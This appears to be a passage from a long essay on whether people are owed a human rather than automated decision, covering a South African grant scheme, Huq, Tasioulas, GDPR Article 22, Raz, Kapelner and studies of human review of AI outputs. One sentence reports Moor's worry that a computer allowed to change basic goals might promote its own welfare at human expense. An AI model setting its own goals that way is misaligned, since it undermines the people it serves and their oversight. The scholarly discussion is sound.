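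In the abstract of a 2023 version, Tasioulas says that people neglect explainability, answerability and reciprocity when they look only at results. He doesn't think these considerations rule out AI judges in every context.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument about "role-reversibility" helps to explain reciprocity. According to Jotwell, they hold that in a liberal democracy, people who judge others must be open to judgment themselves. A caseworker could lose her job and have to apply for the grant, and a judge who sends someone to prison could one day face a judge too. The grant software can never be in the applicant's position.

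This is a real difference, but it isn't obvious why it matters. It may make human deciders more careful, in which case their decisions should be better. Or it may matter because the claimant and the caseworker are equals who live under the same rules. But the ministers who wrote the regulations and the officials who bought the software live under those rules too. The man with the hidden salary could answer that none of them considered him individually. The disagreement is then about whether equals owe each other only fair rules or individual attention as well.

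In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) use the value of equality to argue for the opposite conclusion. A claimant whose grant depends on a caseworker's discretion is in the caseworker's power, and may feel she has to be grateful and polite. If a system applies the rules without discretion, no caseworker has that power over her. This is a serious objection to treating human judgment as the respectful option. However, automation may only move the power elsewhere. In the South African scheme, a claimant has little influence over the people who decided to count her deposits.

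Tasioulas's question is also about rational autonomy, not humanity or feeling. He says current systems lack it, but a system that could assess its own goals and act on the reasons it found would seem to meet his condition, whether or not it had experiences. Role-reversibility is harder for a machine to achieve, because it would need something to lose.

### Huq's case against the right

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that none of the usual justifications supports a general right to a human decision, although stories like this make such a right attractive.

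He first asks what the right would require. People choose the data and goals of every machine-learning system, so some human judgment goes into all of its decisions. The right is therefore meaningful only if it requires a person to exercise judgment after the system has classified the individual.

Huq doubts that dignity can justify a right to a human decision. The word is vague, and one survey found US Supreme Court justices using it in five senses. He also questions the assumption that humans treat people with more respect than machines do. A welfare claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes her. She might find a machine less humiliating, just as some users of the therapy chatbot Woebot said it was easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

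This is a good reason not to idealise human officials. But a machine can avoid humiliating people without respecting them, as a parking meter does. A defender of dignity could also say that claimants are owed a decent official rather than a choice between a rude one and a machine.

Another possible justification is that a person can show mercy. Huq answers that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. That is true, but a dying prisoner could still have a right to *ask* for mercy from someone with the power to grant it.

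Huq's most practical objection is that human review can increase mistakes. In 2005, the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and nearly doubled in some places. Studies have found that probation officers' changes to a formula's risk ratings made the ratings less accurate overall.

Restricting review to people who lost might not solve the problem, because people who deserved to lose will also appeal. Suppose 1,000 refused claimants ask for a human review, and the system was wrong about 150 of them. The reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful refusals, but also 20% of the correct ones:

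wrongful refusals corrected = 150 × 80% = 120

correct refusals overturned = 850 × 20% = 170

The review introduced 50 more mistakes than it corrected. Whether it did more harm than good depends on how bad each mistake was. If refusing a household that needs the grant is twice as bad as paying one that doesn't qualify, the review prevented 240 units of harm and caused 170. Huq is right that mistaken approvals do harm, since the money could have gone to someone in need. But the number of errors alone can't show that people are better off without a review.

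He adds that new facts often make no difference, because the law may limit which facts count. If the system leaves out something important, he would improve the system for everyone instead of correcting one decision at a time. This argument suits a clear rule such as a speed limit, but it is less convincing for the claimant with the funeral money, because the parties disagree about whether the law counts that money. Somebody also has to notice that funerals matter before anyone can add them to the system, and individual complaints are one way to learn this.

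Improving the system may take years, while the claimant needs food now. Huq replies that a mistaken decision doesn't by itself show that she was wronged, since we accept that criminal trials sometimes convict innocent people. But we accept this partly because people who are convicted can appeal.

Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". By this he means at least that the system doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common standards of performance. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also supports asking for better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

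Huq and Tasioulas disagree less than it might seem. Huq defends using machines for predictions that governments make in large numbers, such as who will miss a court date. He considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, and says that many questions in civil and criminal trials have one. Tasioulas is writing about appeal judges, and Huq would not give most of their work to a machine either. Huq wrote in 2020, before language models could discuss people's reasons with them, so his exception for ethical decisions may now be harder to defend on technical grounds alone.

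### A human, a hearing, reasons or an appeal

Someone who complains that a machine didn't understand them may want one of several things, and some of these don't require a human.

A hearing lets people present their case before the decision is final, which is mainly what the woman with the funeral money needed. A language model could ask her what the deposits were for, read the undertaker's invoice and approve the claim. The hearing would be a sham if her answers couldn't change the result, but an agency could test whether they can by varying them. Human hearings can also be shams, as in the South African tribunal, whose rules prevent its members from considering the invoice.

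People also want reasons. Huq points out that governments often act without giving any, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Reasons are especially useful to someone who wants to contest a decision. A machine can write reasons, but they may not be what led to its decision. An agency could reduce this problem by treating the stated reason as binding. If a letter refuses a claim because the claimant has a regular income, and she proves that she doesn't, the agency would have to withdraw the refusal, even if something else led the system to refuse the claim.

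An appeal should give the claimant a real chance of a different result. Given the same file, the same model would probably repeat its mistake. A separate system with different training might catch some errors. But the claimant may want to argue that the rule itself is unlawful, as the challengers did in the High Court, and that appeal has to reach someone with the authority to set the rule aside.

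Even if machines supplied all of this, a person might still want somebody to answer for the decision. A caseworker who refuses a grant may have to explain herself to the claimant, apologise if she was wrong and live with what she did. An agency could appoint an official to answer for thousands of automated refusals. The official could apologise and pay compensation, but she would be answering for the system rather than for her own judgment of each claimant.

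That may be enough for a R370 grant, where a prompt hearing and a usable appeal would probably do the claimant more good than a human signature. A prison sentence is different, because the court also condemns the prisoner for what he did. If condemnation means one member of a community holding another responsible, a machine might set the right sentence length without condemning him. The argument is stronger here than for benefits or credit, but it depends on condemnation being an important part of punishment.

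Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for arrangements in which elites get human treatment while everyone else gets an automated approximation. In online content moderation, for example, a select few get human review. Well-off people can similarly pay for human lawyers. Even someone who thinks machines decide well could object to such arrangements, because they treat some people's cases as more worthy of attention than others'.

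### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European law already contains a version of this right. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to the solely automated decisions it covers. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

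Article 22 therefore combines a human, a hearing and a form of appeal, but it sets no standard for the quality of any of them. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes the lack of guidance on judging the quality of human review. Australian Public Law's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan for unemployment benefit appeals in Nevada, in which software reads the transcript and evidence and drafts a ruling, and a human referee then reviews and signs it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Article 22 doesn't apply in Nevada, but under a similar arrangement in Europe, a referee could nominally decide an appeal with barely enough time to read the draft.

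A company can also try to avoid the article by dividing a decision between two organisations. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it declined to give the details. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, even though SCHUFA only supplied the score and the lender refused the loan. Otherwise, the lender could have claimed that its own staff made the decision when the score had determined the outcome.

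The judgment is based on what determines the result rather than who announces it, so it is harder to satisfy the law by adding a person who passes on the machine's answer. But it doesn't give the woman a right to a lender who understands her life.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. One change was meant to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would favour companies that automate ordinary contract decisions, and weaken the idea that human decisions are the norm and automation needs special justification.

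Lawmakers can create such a right without agreeing on its purpose. Shany (2023) examines the justifications supporters have offered for new human rights, including this one, and counts broad political support among them, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem. Political support can explain why a right exists, but a court can't use it to decide whether a five-minute review respects that right.

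### Experiments on machine decisions and empathy

Many people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. In a series of studies by Bigman and Gray (2018), *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, participants preferred human deciders in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the machine's decision turned out well. This aversion was linked to the belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to an advisory role looked promising as a way to reduce the aversion, but eliminating it was hard.

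People's aversion to machine decisions is linked to their belief that machines lack minds, which fits the idea that people want a decider who could understand them. But the evidence is partly correlational, and people who already dislike a machine's decision might describe the machine as mindless for that reason. Even if the belief causes the aversion, that doesn't show that a mind would improve the decision.

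Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. They also varied whether the person concerned got a hearing and how easy the decision was to understand. People rated the AI proceedings as less fair, but a hearing and a clearer decision narrowed the gap.

Whether a hearing narrows the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges can depend on whether the human judge also offers one. Suppose people rate a human judge's fairness at 4 out of 7 without a hearing and 5 with one, and an AI judge's at 3 and 4. An AI judge who offers a hearing then seems as fair as a human who doesn't, but less fair than a human who does. A government that replaced human judges who skip hearings with AI judges who hold them wouldn't reduce perceived fairness. But it could increase perceived fairness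 by having the human judges hold hearings instead, if it could afford to.

Chen and colleagues also found that the gap seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts that the judge understood the person's perspective. This is a problem for anyone who cites public opinion to support a right to be understood. Perhaps people mostly want a careful decision and assume that a human will be more careful.

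Understanding seems to matter more when people want comfort. Yin and colleagues (2024) had people describe a difficult situation and then read a reply. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by people, but they felt less heard when a reply was labelled as coming from AI. Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave people only AI-generated replies, and people found the ones labelled as human more empathic and supportive. The label mattered most when the reply expressed shared feeling or care rather than just understanding.

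The label changed people's ratings of similar text. This could be called a bias, or people may have been rating more than the text. A friend's letter of condolence is worth less to you if you learn that software wrote it, even if the words are the same, because you valued that your friend had thought about you. Someone who feels this way isn't making a mistake about the letter. It is less clear that the same applies to a grant decision, where the claimant has asked for money, not sympathy.

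### When acceptance matters

These experiments all measured how people felt about the decisions, not whether the decisions were any good. A defendant may feel heard when a judge nods kindly at him, even if she has already written the verdict. People can also reject a method that makes better decisions. In 2018, according to Huq, community pressure led the city of Flint, Michigan, to stop using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Residents more readily accepted having people choose where to dig, but those people found far fewer defective pipes.

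In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) objects to an ethics of AI that aims only to satisfy people's preferences. If he is right, a system's popularity does not determine whether it treats people properly.

But courts have a special reason to care about acceptance, because they depend on people obeying decisions they dislike. The *Sir Francis Burt Oration* (2023) describes judicial power as resting on consent and on confidence in the courts. In June 2026, the retired UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sumption predicted that people will accept a loss less readily if it seems to come from a machine, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He also argues that judges need empathy and a moral and emotional response to the case, but this is a claim about the quality of their decisions, and his prediction about acceptance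 could be true even if it is false.

Public distrust of machine decisions could also fade. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects people to gain confidence in these decisions once they prove at least as reliable as human ones. Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with calculations such as damages for personal injury. If Vos is right, an argument based on public confidence can justify caution now but not a permanent ban.

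*I would rather be judged by a robot* (Inforrm's Blog, 2026) makes a bolder case. It is an edited debate speech billed as the work of the AI model Claude, "as told to" the lawyer Zoe McCallum, with a warning that the views aren't necessarily those of either. It promises consistent decisions, more transparent reasoning and less delay. Less delay is the most relevant advantage here, because anyone who says that people are owed a human judge also has to consider what they are owed during the wait. The backlog in England's Crown Court reached 80,000 cases, and some defendants and complainants wait three to five years for a trial.

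The other advantages mostly concern how good the decisions are, so citing them doesn't answer someone who thinks a correct decision can still wrong him. Downes (2026) complains in a short reply that the speech never explains why being judged by a machine feels wrong. He attributes the feeling to countless subtle differences between cases, which people sense and machines miss. But this explanation also concerns the quality of decisions, and a better machine might remove the problem.

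Neilson (2026), in *The AI fear keeping a chief justice up at night*, reports that Western Australia's chief justice, Peter Quinlan, fears AI might one day produce fairer outcomes than human judges ever could. Lee (2026), an Australian federal judge, thinks AI matters most because it makes us ask what people do when they exercise judgment. The legal scholar Appleby (2026) also discusses the subject in *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

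Acceptance matters in itself when it gives a decider the right to decide. When two companies agree to let an arbitrator settle their dispute, part of the arbitrator's authority comes from their agreement. They could choose a machine in the same way. Vos says eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention, but he thinks courts may be unable to impose a machine's judgment on people who haven't freely agreed to it.

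Consent means less when the alternative is bad. A person who can get a decision from a machine in minutes or from a judge in four years may choose the machine without thinking it is a proper judge. Applicants for the South African grant don't even have that choice, because they can only apply through the electronic platform.

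## What authority humans should keep over automated decisions

Suppose tests showed that an improved version of the South African grant software decided claims better than any caseworker. The agency could still have good reasons to keep a person in charge of it, because the ability to decide well doesn't give anyone the authority to decide. If the tests instead showed that the software decided badly, having a caseworker check its decisions would help only if she could tell the bad ones from the good ones. So even if we knew which mental states a good decision needs, we would still have to work out how much control people should keep.

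### Three rules about what computers may decide

Moor looked for a general rule about which decisions computers should never make. He considered three that sound sensible and rejected them all.

Moor uses medicine as a counterexample to the rule that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. If a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives than people's did, wanting to keep making these decisions ourselves would be a poor reason to let patients die. The rule still has some appeal, because people enjoy running their own lives. A computer could competently decide which shoe someone should put on first in the morning, but this would be a pointless intrusion.

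Another rule is that computers should never make decisions that humans make better. Moor replied that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, is so boring or dangerous that it might be right to accept somewhat worse decisions to spare people from it. This reply works best when the mistakes are minor, or when the people who escape the work are also the ones harmed by the mistakes. Checking bank statements all day is boring too, but if software did it worse, caseworkers would escape the boredom while claimants were harmed by the mistakes.

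The last rule is that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. Moor found this the most reasonable of the three, but he imagined a case in which computers drive cars much more safely than people do and the accident rate soars whenever people override them. The moral case for making an override impossible would then be strong.

The example is a convincing case against letting a passenger grab the wheel, but it doesn't show that nobody should be able to take the cars off the road. If a software update made them all misread a new kind of sign, someone would need that power. A person who drives worse than the computer may still be able to notice that accidents have doubled, so she could be a good judge of whether to keep the system even if she is a bad judge of its individual decisions.

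### The limit on goals and values

Moor rejected these rules because breaking them sometimes has much better results. But he thought computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. His examples include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. We judge other decisions by these goals, and he thought there were no further goals by which to judge the goals themselves. A computer that could change them might promote its own welfare at our expense. He thought this limit would still let computers make nearly every other kind of decision, because people rarely change their basic goals.

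Many ordinary decisions require a choice between values. Nearly everyone thinks that human life matters more than arriving early, but that doesn't determine how fast a driverless car should go. At 5 km/h it would hardly ever kill anyone, but nobody would use it. To choose a speed, the car needs some rate for trading risk against time.

The same problem comes up if the grant agency has a backlog and lets a program choose which claim to handle first. Suppose the program calculates

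priority = need + w × days waited

and one claimant has a need of 8 and has waited 5 days, while another has a need of 5 and has waited 25 days. If w is 0.1, the needier claimant comes first, by 8.5 to 7.5. If w is 0.2, the one who has waited longer comes first, by 10 to 9. The agency can't avoid the question by leaving w out, because that has the same effect as setting it to zero.

In a paper in the Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tomislav Bracanović asks who should choose the "ethics settings" that determine whom a driverless car protects in a crash. Passengers would mostly choose to protect themselves, and he thinks there are also strong objections to letting governments decide who lives. He suggests having no ethics settings. But the car will still brake or steer in some direction, so it's hard to see how this avoids the choice. Some other part of the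 program would determine who gets hurt, perhaps without anyone having thought about it.

Moor's limit is easy to respect if officials choose w themselves, but harder to apply if the program learns w from thousands of past decisions. Officials may have rushed the oldest files because those claimants complained the most, and the program would then learn a priority that nobody endorsed. In the same journal issue, Zsolt Kapelner points out that people also get their first values from parents and teachers. We still say they make their own value judgements if they develop those values independently enough, and an algorithm might do the same. If he is right, there's no sharp point at which a system stops applying our values and starts setting its own.

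Kapelner also denies that all basic values are equally good, since Nazi Germany's were clearly worse than many alternatives. Someone could therefore argue that a very capable computer might choose better basic goals than we would. This wouldn't fully answer Moor, who set the limit partly because we want computers to work for *our* ends. We could want that even if we aren't the best judges of ends.

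An automated system can also shift people's priorities without making decisions for them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes experiments in which judges, law students and others made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score seems to have made them give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, without their realising it. The same effect in a real court would change a judge's priorities even though she still made every decision.

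Moor's limit therefore seems too strict if it forbids a computer to make any trade-off between values. A weaker, more practical version would require that people be able to find out which trade-offs a system makes and change them. An official can find the trade-off in the formula above by reading the value of w, but testers would have to infer a large neural network's trade-offs by comparing many pairs of claims.

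### Raz on when a directive binds

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by trying to work out for yourself what those reasons require. Suppose two neighbours ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute about a fence. She should base her ruling on the reasons that already apply to them, such as where the boundary runs. The neighbours should then follow her ruling instead of acting on those reasons directly, because if each weighed it against his own opinion of the boundary, they would soon be arguing again.

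An experiment described in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) shows why following a directive can be better than weighing it. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they saw an AI system's answers before deciding. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its help, so always accepting its answers would have been worse than having no help. Raz was writing mainly about directives to act, but by similar reasoning the system has something like authority over these people on hotel reviews and is only a useful adviser on birds.

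This account appears not to require a conscious authority, because it depends on whether people do better with the directives than without them, not on what the authority experiences. Raz did hold that a directive must at least be presented as someone's view of what people ought to do. A thermometer reading of −20°C gives me a reason to wear a coat, but it isn't presented as anyone's view that I should. A grant agency could meet this condition by adopting the software's output as its own view. A language model might meet it on its own if functional belief is enough for having a view. Neither obviously requires consciousness.

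Raz later added that authority extends only to decisions where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. This condition keeps the sensible part of the rule about decisions that humans want to make. Under it, a computer would have no authority over whom someone marries, and probably none over which shoe they put on first, but it could have authority over the dose of an antibiotic.

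His account is harder to apply to the claimant than to the caseworker. The caseworker already has reason to pay people who qualify and refuse those who don't, and if software helps her do this, its recommendations may bind her. The claimant is being refused money, not guided in how to act. She may have reason to accept the results of a fair scheme, but someone would have to show that the scheme is fair, and showing that the software is accurate is only part of this.

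### Rule by algorithms

Raz's account might seem to justify a great deal of automation. If algorithms made all political decisions much better than people do, citizens might follow their own reasons best by obeying them. In *Why not Rule by Algorithms?*, Kapelner asks what would be wrong with this. In his scenario, many separate algorithms share the work without together forming a mind. Nobody controls them or can predict exactly what they will decide, but a constitution still protects people's basic rights.

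Kapelner first considers David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Citizens could reasonably suspect experts of hidden bias, perhaps because most experts come from rich families, so experts can't justify their power to everyone merely by pointing to the good results they expect. Citizens could suspect algorithms of hidden bias too, but Kapelner thinks the argument fails against rule by algorithms. Rulers owe everyone a justification because it is normally wrong for one person to subject another to their private will. Algorithms have no private will, so under their rule nobody stands above anybody else.

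On this argument, the algorithms' lack of a mind is an advantage, because the objection to a human dictator would also apply to an artificial person with desires of its own.

Kapelner's own objection is that citizens would lose their freedom. He imagines that a scientist puts a chip in his brain that picks an option at random whenever he would make a career decision. The scientist neither controls his choices nor learns what they are, but Kapelner has still lost the freedom to choose his work. He concludes that people can become unfree just because their will stops mattering, even if nobody else's will replaces it. In a society ruled by algorithms, what citizens wanted would make no difference to the rules they lived under.

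The brain chip comparison is imperfect because a person's career is theirs to decide, whereas one voter among 20 million never decided the country's laws and so has much less to lose. Kapelner relies here on Ronald Dworkin's view that we take part in politics as moral agents only if we sense that what we do can make a difference. He acknowledges that some philosophers deny that the right to take part in politics is part of freedom. He also says that citizens could change the arrangement with a major effort. If they could vote to end it at the next election, their will would still matter, so the objection is strongest when people can't realistically take their power back.

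Kapelner warns that partial automation can also weaken democratic control. The grant scheme suggests that this might happen when software learns its own rules. The campaigners who challenged the scheme in court could read the regulations, find the threshold and the bank check, and argue that they were unlawful. If the software had learned its own definition of "income" from past decisions, people would have found it much harder to identify a rule to challenge or vote against. This is a reason to keep the rules public and open to change, but it doesn't show that a person has to apply them to each claim.

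### Who answers for a decision

Moor thought responsibility was the right thing to worry about. Computers can cause bad outcomes, but he held that the kind he was discussing, which are not persons, can't be morally or legally responsible for them. "One cannot sue a computer," he wrote. People therefore have a continuing duty to ask how competent a computer is, how anyone has shown this, and why it is better than a human decider in the particular situation. He feared economic pressure would stop them from asking.

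Many people conclude from this that a human must control each decision. When a serious decision goes wrong, somebody should answer for it. If the system can't be blamed, a person must answer for it. But it is unfair to blame someone for something she couldn't influence, so whoever answers for the decision needs real control over it.

Fabio Tollon discusses the worry that increasingly independent machines will create "responsibility gaps", where we can't tell whom to hold responsible for harm. People may badly want to punish someone and find no suitable person to punish. He also sets out Deborah Johnson's view that a program's purposes always come from people. A trading program, for example, buys shares for a client much as a stockbroker used to, and the client and the designers have settled in advance what it is for. Johnson's view makes the gap look smaller than people fear, but a designer's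 purpose doesn't establish who was at fault when a system does something nobody intended or foresaw.

When an automated decision goes wrong, agencies often blame whoever was closest to it. Green recounts how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the officers. The chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but Green argues that the chief and the companies should have answered for choosing to use such a system.

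The argument from responsibility therefore supports human control over the software's rules and whether to use it, rather than the case-by-case approval people usually take it to support. A caseworker who has to approve 200 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each. She may be able to overturn one, but she can't change the income threshold or stop using the software. The people who can do those things have enough control to be fairly blamed. It would be a mistake to make her sign each decision just so that there is someone to blame.

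Compensation is simpler, because it doesn't depend on blame. An employer may have to pay for damage an employee caused, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and an agency could pay for its software's mistakes on the same basis. This also suggests that people would remain answerable even if machines could be blamed, since employers remain responsible even though their employees can be blamed.

### Whether oversight improves decisions

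Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. In over 95% of the human–AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by how widely individual scores vary:

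| How people and AI together compared with | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

So people usually decided better with the AI than without it. But where the AI was the better decider, letting a person make the final decision led to worse results than leaving it to the AI. The benefit to a grant agency of combining the two therefore depends partly on how it makes decisions now. Good software should help caseworkers who currently decide everything, but adding caseworkers may make decisions worse if good software already makes them all.

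Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference on average. In the few experiments where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

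Green reached a similar conclusion about government. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of public algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made *solely* by machine, as Article 22 does, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. South Africa also has a default ban of this sort, which evidently didn't prevent the grant scheme.

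Giving the overseer real discretion doesn't necessarily help, because people often defer to a system that is wrong and also reject good advice. Police in London believed that matches from a facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often detained defendants whom a risk formula recommended releasing, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. Concerns that the formula leaves out may justify detaining more people, but the racial difference is much harder to defend.

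Green mentions one case that is more encouraging, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's errors. His evidence is also several years old. But he gives a general reason to expect trouble with human oversight. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than their original job.

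Newer work suggests that the experiments may make people look worse than they need to be. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. In a typical study, people did 30 tasks in a single session, had no practice, and never found out whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any conditions that gave people this feedback. These are the estimated effects of the combination, compared with whichever was better alone, in the May 2026 version of the analysis:

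| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Explanations plausibly help only people who can find out whether the ones they believed were any good. But the positive figures are so uncertain that the true effects could be zero or negative, and the figure for feedback with explanations comes from only 24 results. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about these experiments might explain the difference.

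Many officials wouldn't get this feedback at work. Bail judges get none about the people they jail, and a caseworker who refuses a claim learns she was wrong only if the claimant wins an appeal.

These experiments also provide little evidence about rare disasters. A person who slightly lowers a system's average accuracy could still be worth having if she notices when it starts refusing everyone, but a session of 30 tasks will almost never include such a failure.

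### When a person adds information and when she adds noise

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 decisions to approve or refuse a grant. She catches and reverses 80% of the system's mistakes, but she also reverses 10% of its correct decisions. Whether she helps depends on how good the system was to begin with:

| Mistakes by the system alone | Mistakes she corrects | Mistakes she adds | Mistakes after review |
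|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 120 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 110 |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 102 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. She greatly improves the worst system, but makes five times as many mistakes as the best one would have made alone. If all mistakes matter equally, her review helps only if more than half of the decisions she reverses were wrong, and this gets harder as the system improves. An agency that upgrades its software but keeps the same review procedure could therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one without noticing.

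A reviewer adds information when she knows something relevant that the system doesn't, such as what is on the undertaker's invoice, and uses it reliably. If she reverses a decision for reasons unrelated to whether it was right, she adds noise, though to her this can feel the same as adding information.

An agency could test whether reviewers' reversals correct mistakes by giving the same files to two reviewers who don't talk to each other. If they reverse completely different decisions, many of their reversals are probably noise. Agreement is less conclusive, since they may share a prejudice. The agency could also add an invoice the system lacked to half of the files and see whether the reviewers then reverse more of the wrong refusals. If they do, it should let them reverse a decision when they can point to a fact the system lacked, and be much more cautious about reversals based on a general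 impression.

Green lists some ways to improve review that deserve more research. Reviewers could write down their own decision before seeing the system's, which makes it harder to simply accept the system's answer. They could also be required to justify each reversal in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Vaccaro and colleagues found three experiments in which people and AI did separate parts of a task. The combination did slightly better than either alone, but with so few results this could easily be luck. For the grant, software might check identity numbers and add up deposits, while a caseworker finds out what unusual deposits were for.

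Green would move most of the oversight away from individual decisions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it was suitable and provide evidence that any planned human review would work. The public could then examine the plan and approve or reject it. This fits well with the useful control people seem to have over whether to use a system, what it aims for, and when to stop. But the woman with the funeral money would still need someone who can look at her invoice this week.

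### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on individual overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

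Article 14 comes close to the rule that humans must always be able to override a computer. Moor's cars would be an awkward case for it, because oversight under the article is meant to reduce risks, and in his example the overrides cause the accidents. But the article says overseers should have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which may allow a system that people can stop but can't correct from moment to moment.

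Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. That is sensible, but Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to show that overseers improve decisions.

These duties don't apply yet. High-risk systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement were due to comply from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. An amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. According to the preamble of the amending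 law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance, which made the duties more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

Other legal systems also rely on a person to make the final decision. Canada's directive on automated decisions, in the 2021 version that Green quotes, lets federal agencies use AI for high-impact decisions only if "the final decision must be made by a human". In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to judges, and if it may,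 the court needed to ask whether it was accurate and fair enough for that use.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them missed 20% of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. More would get past if the same blurry photograph misled them both. According to the European Commission page, however, EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A European police force might therefore not need it before making an arrest like the one in Detroit.
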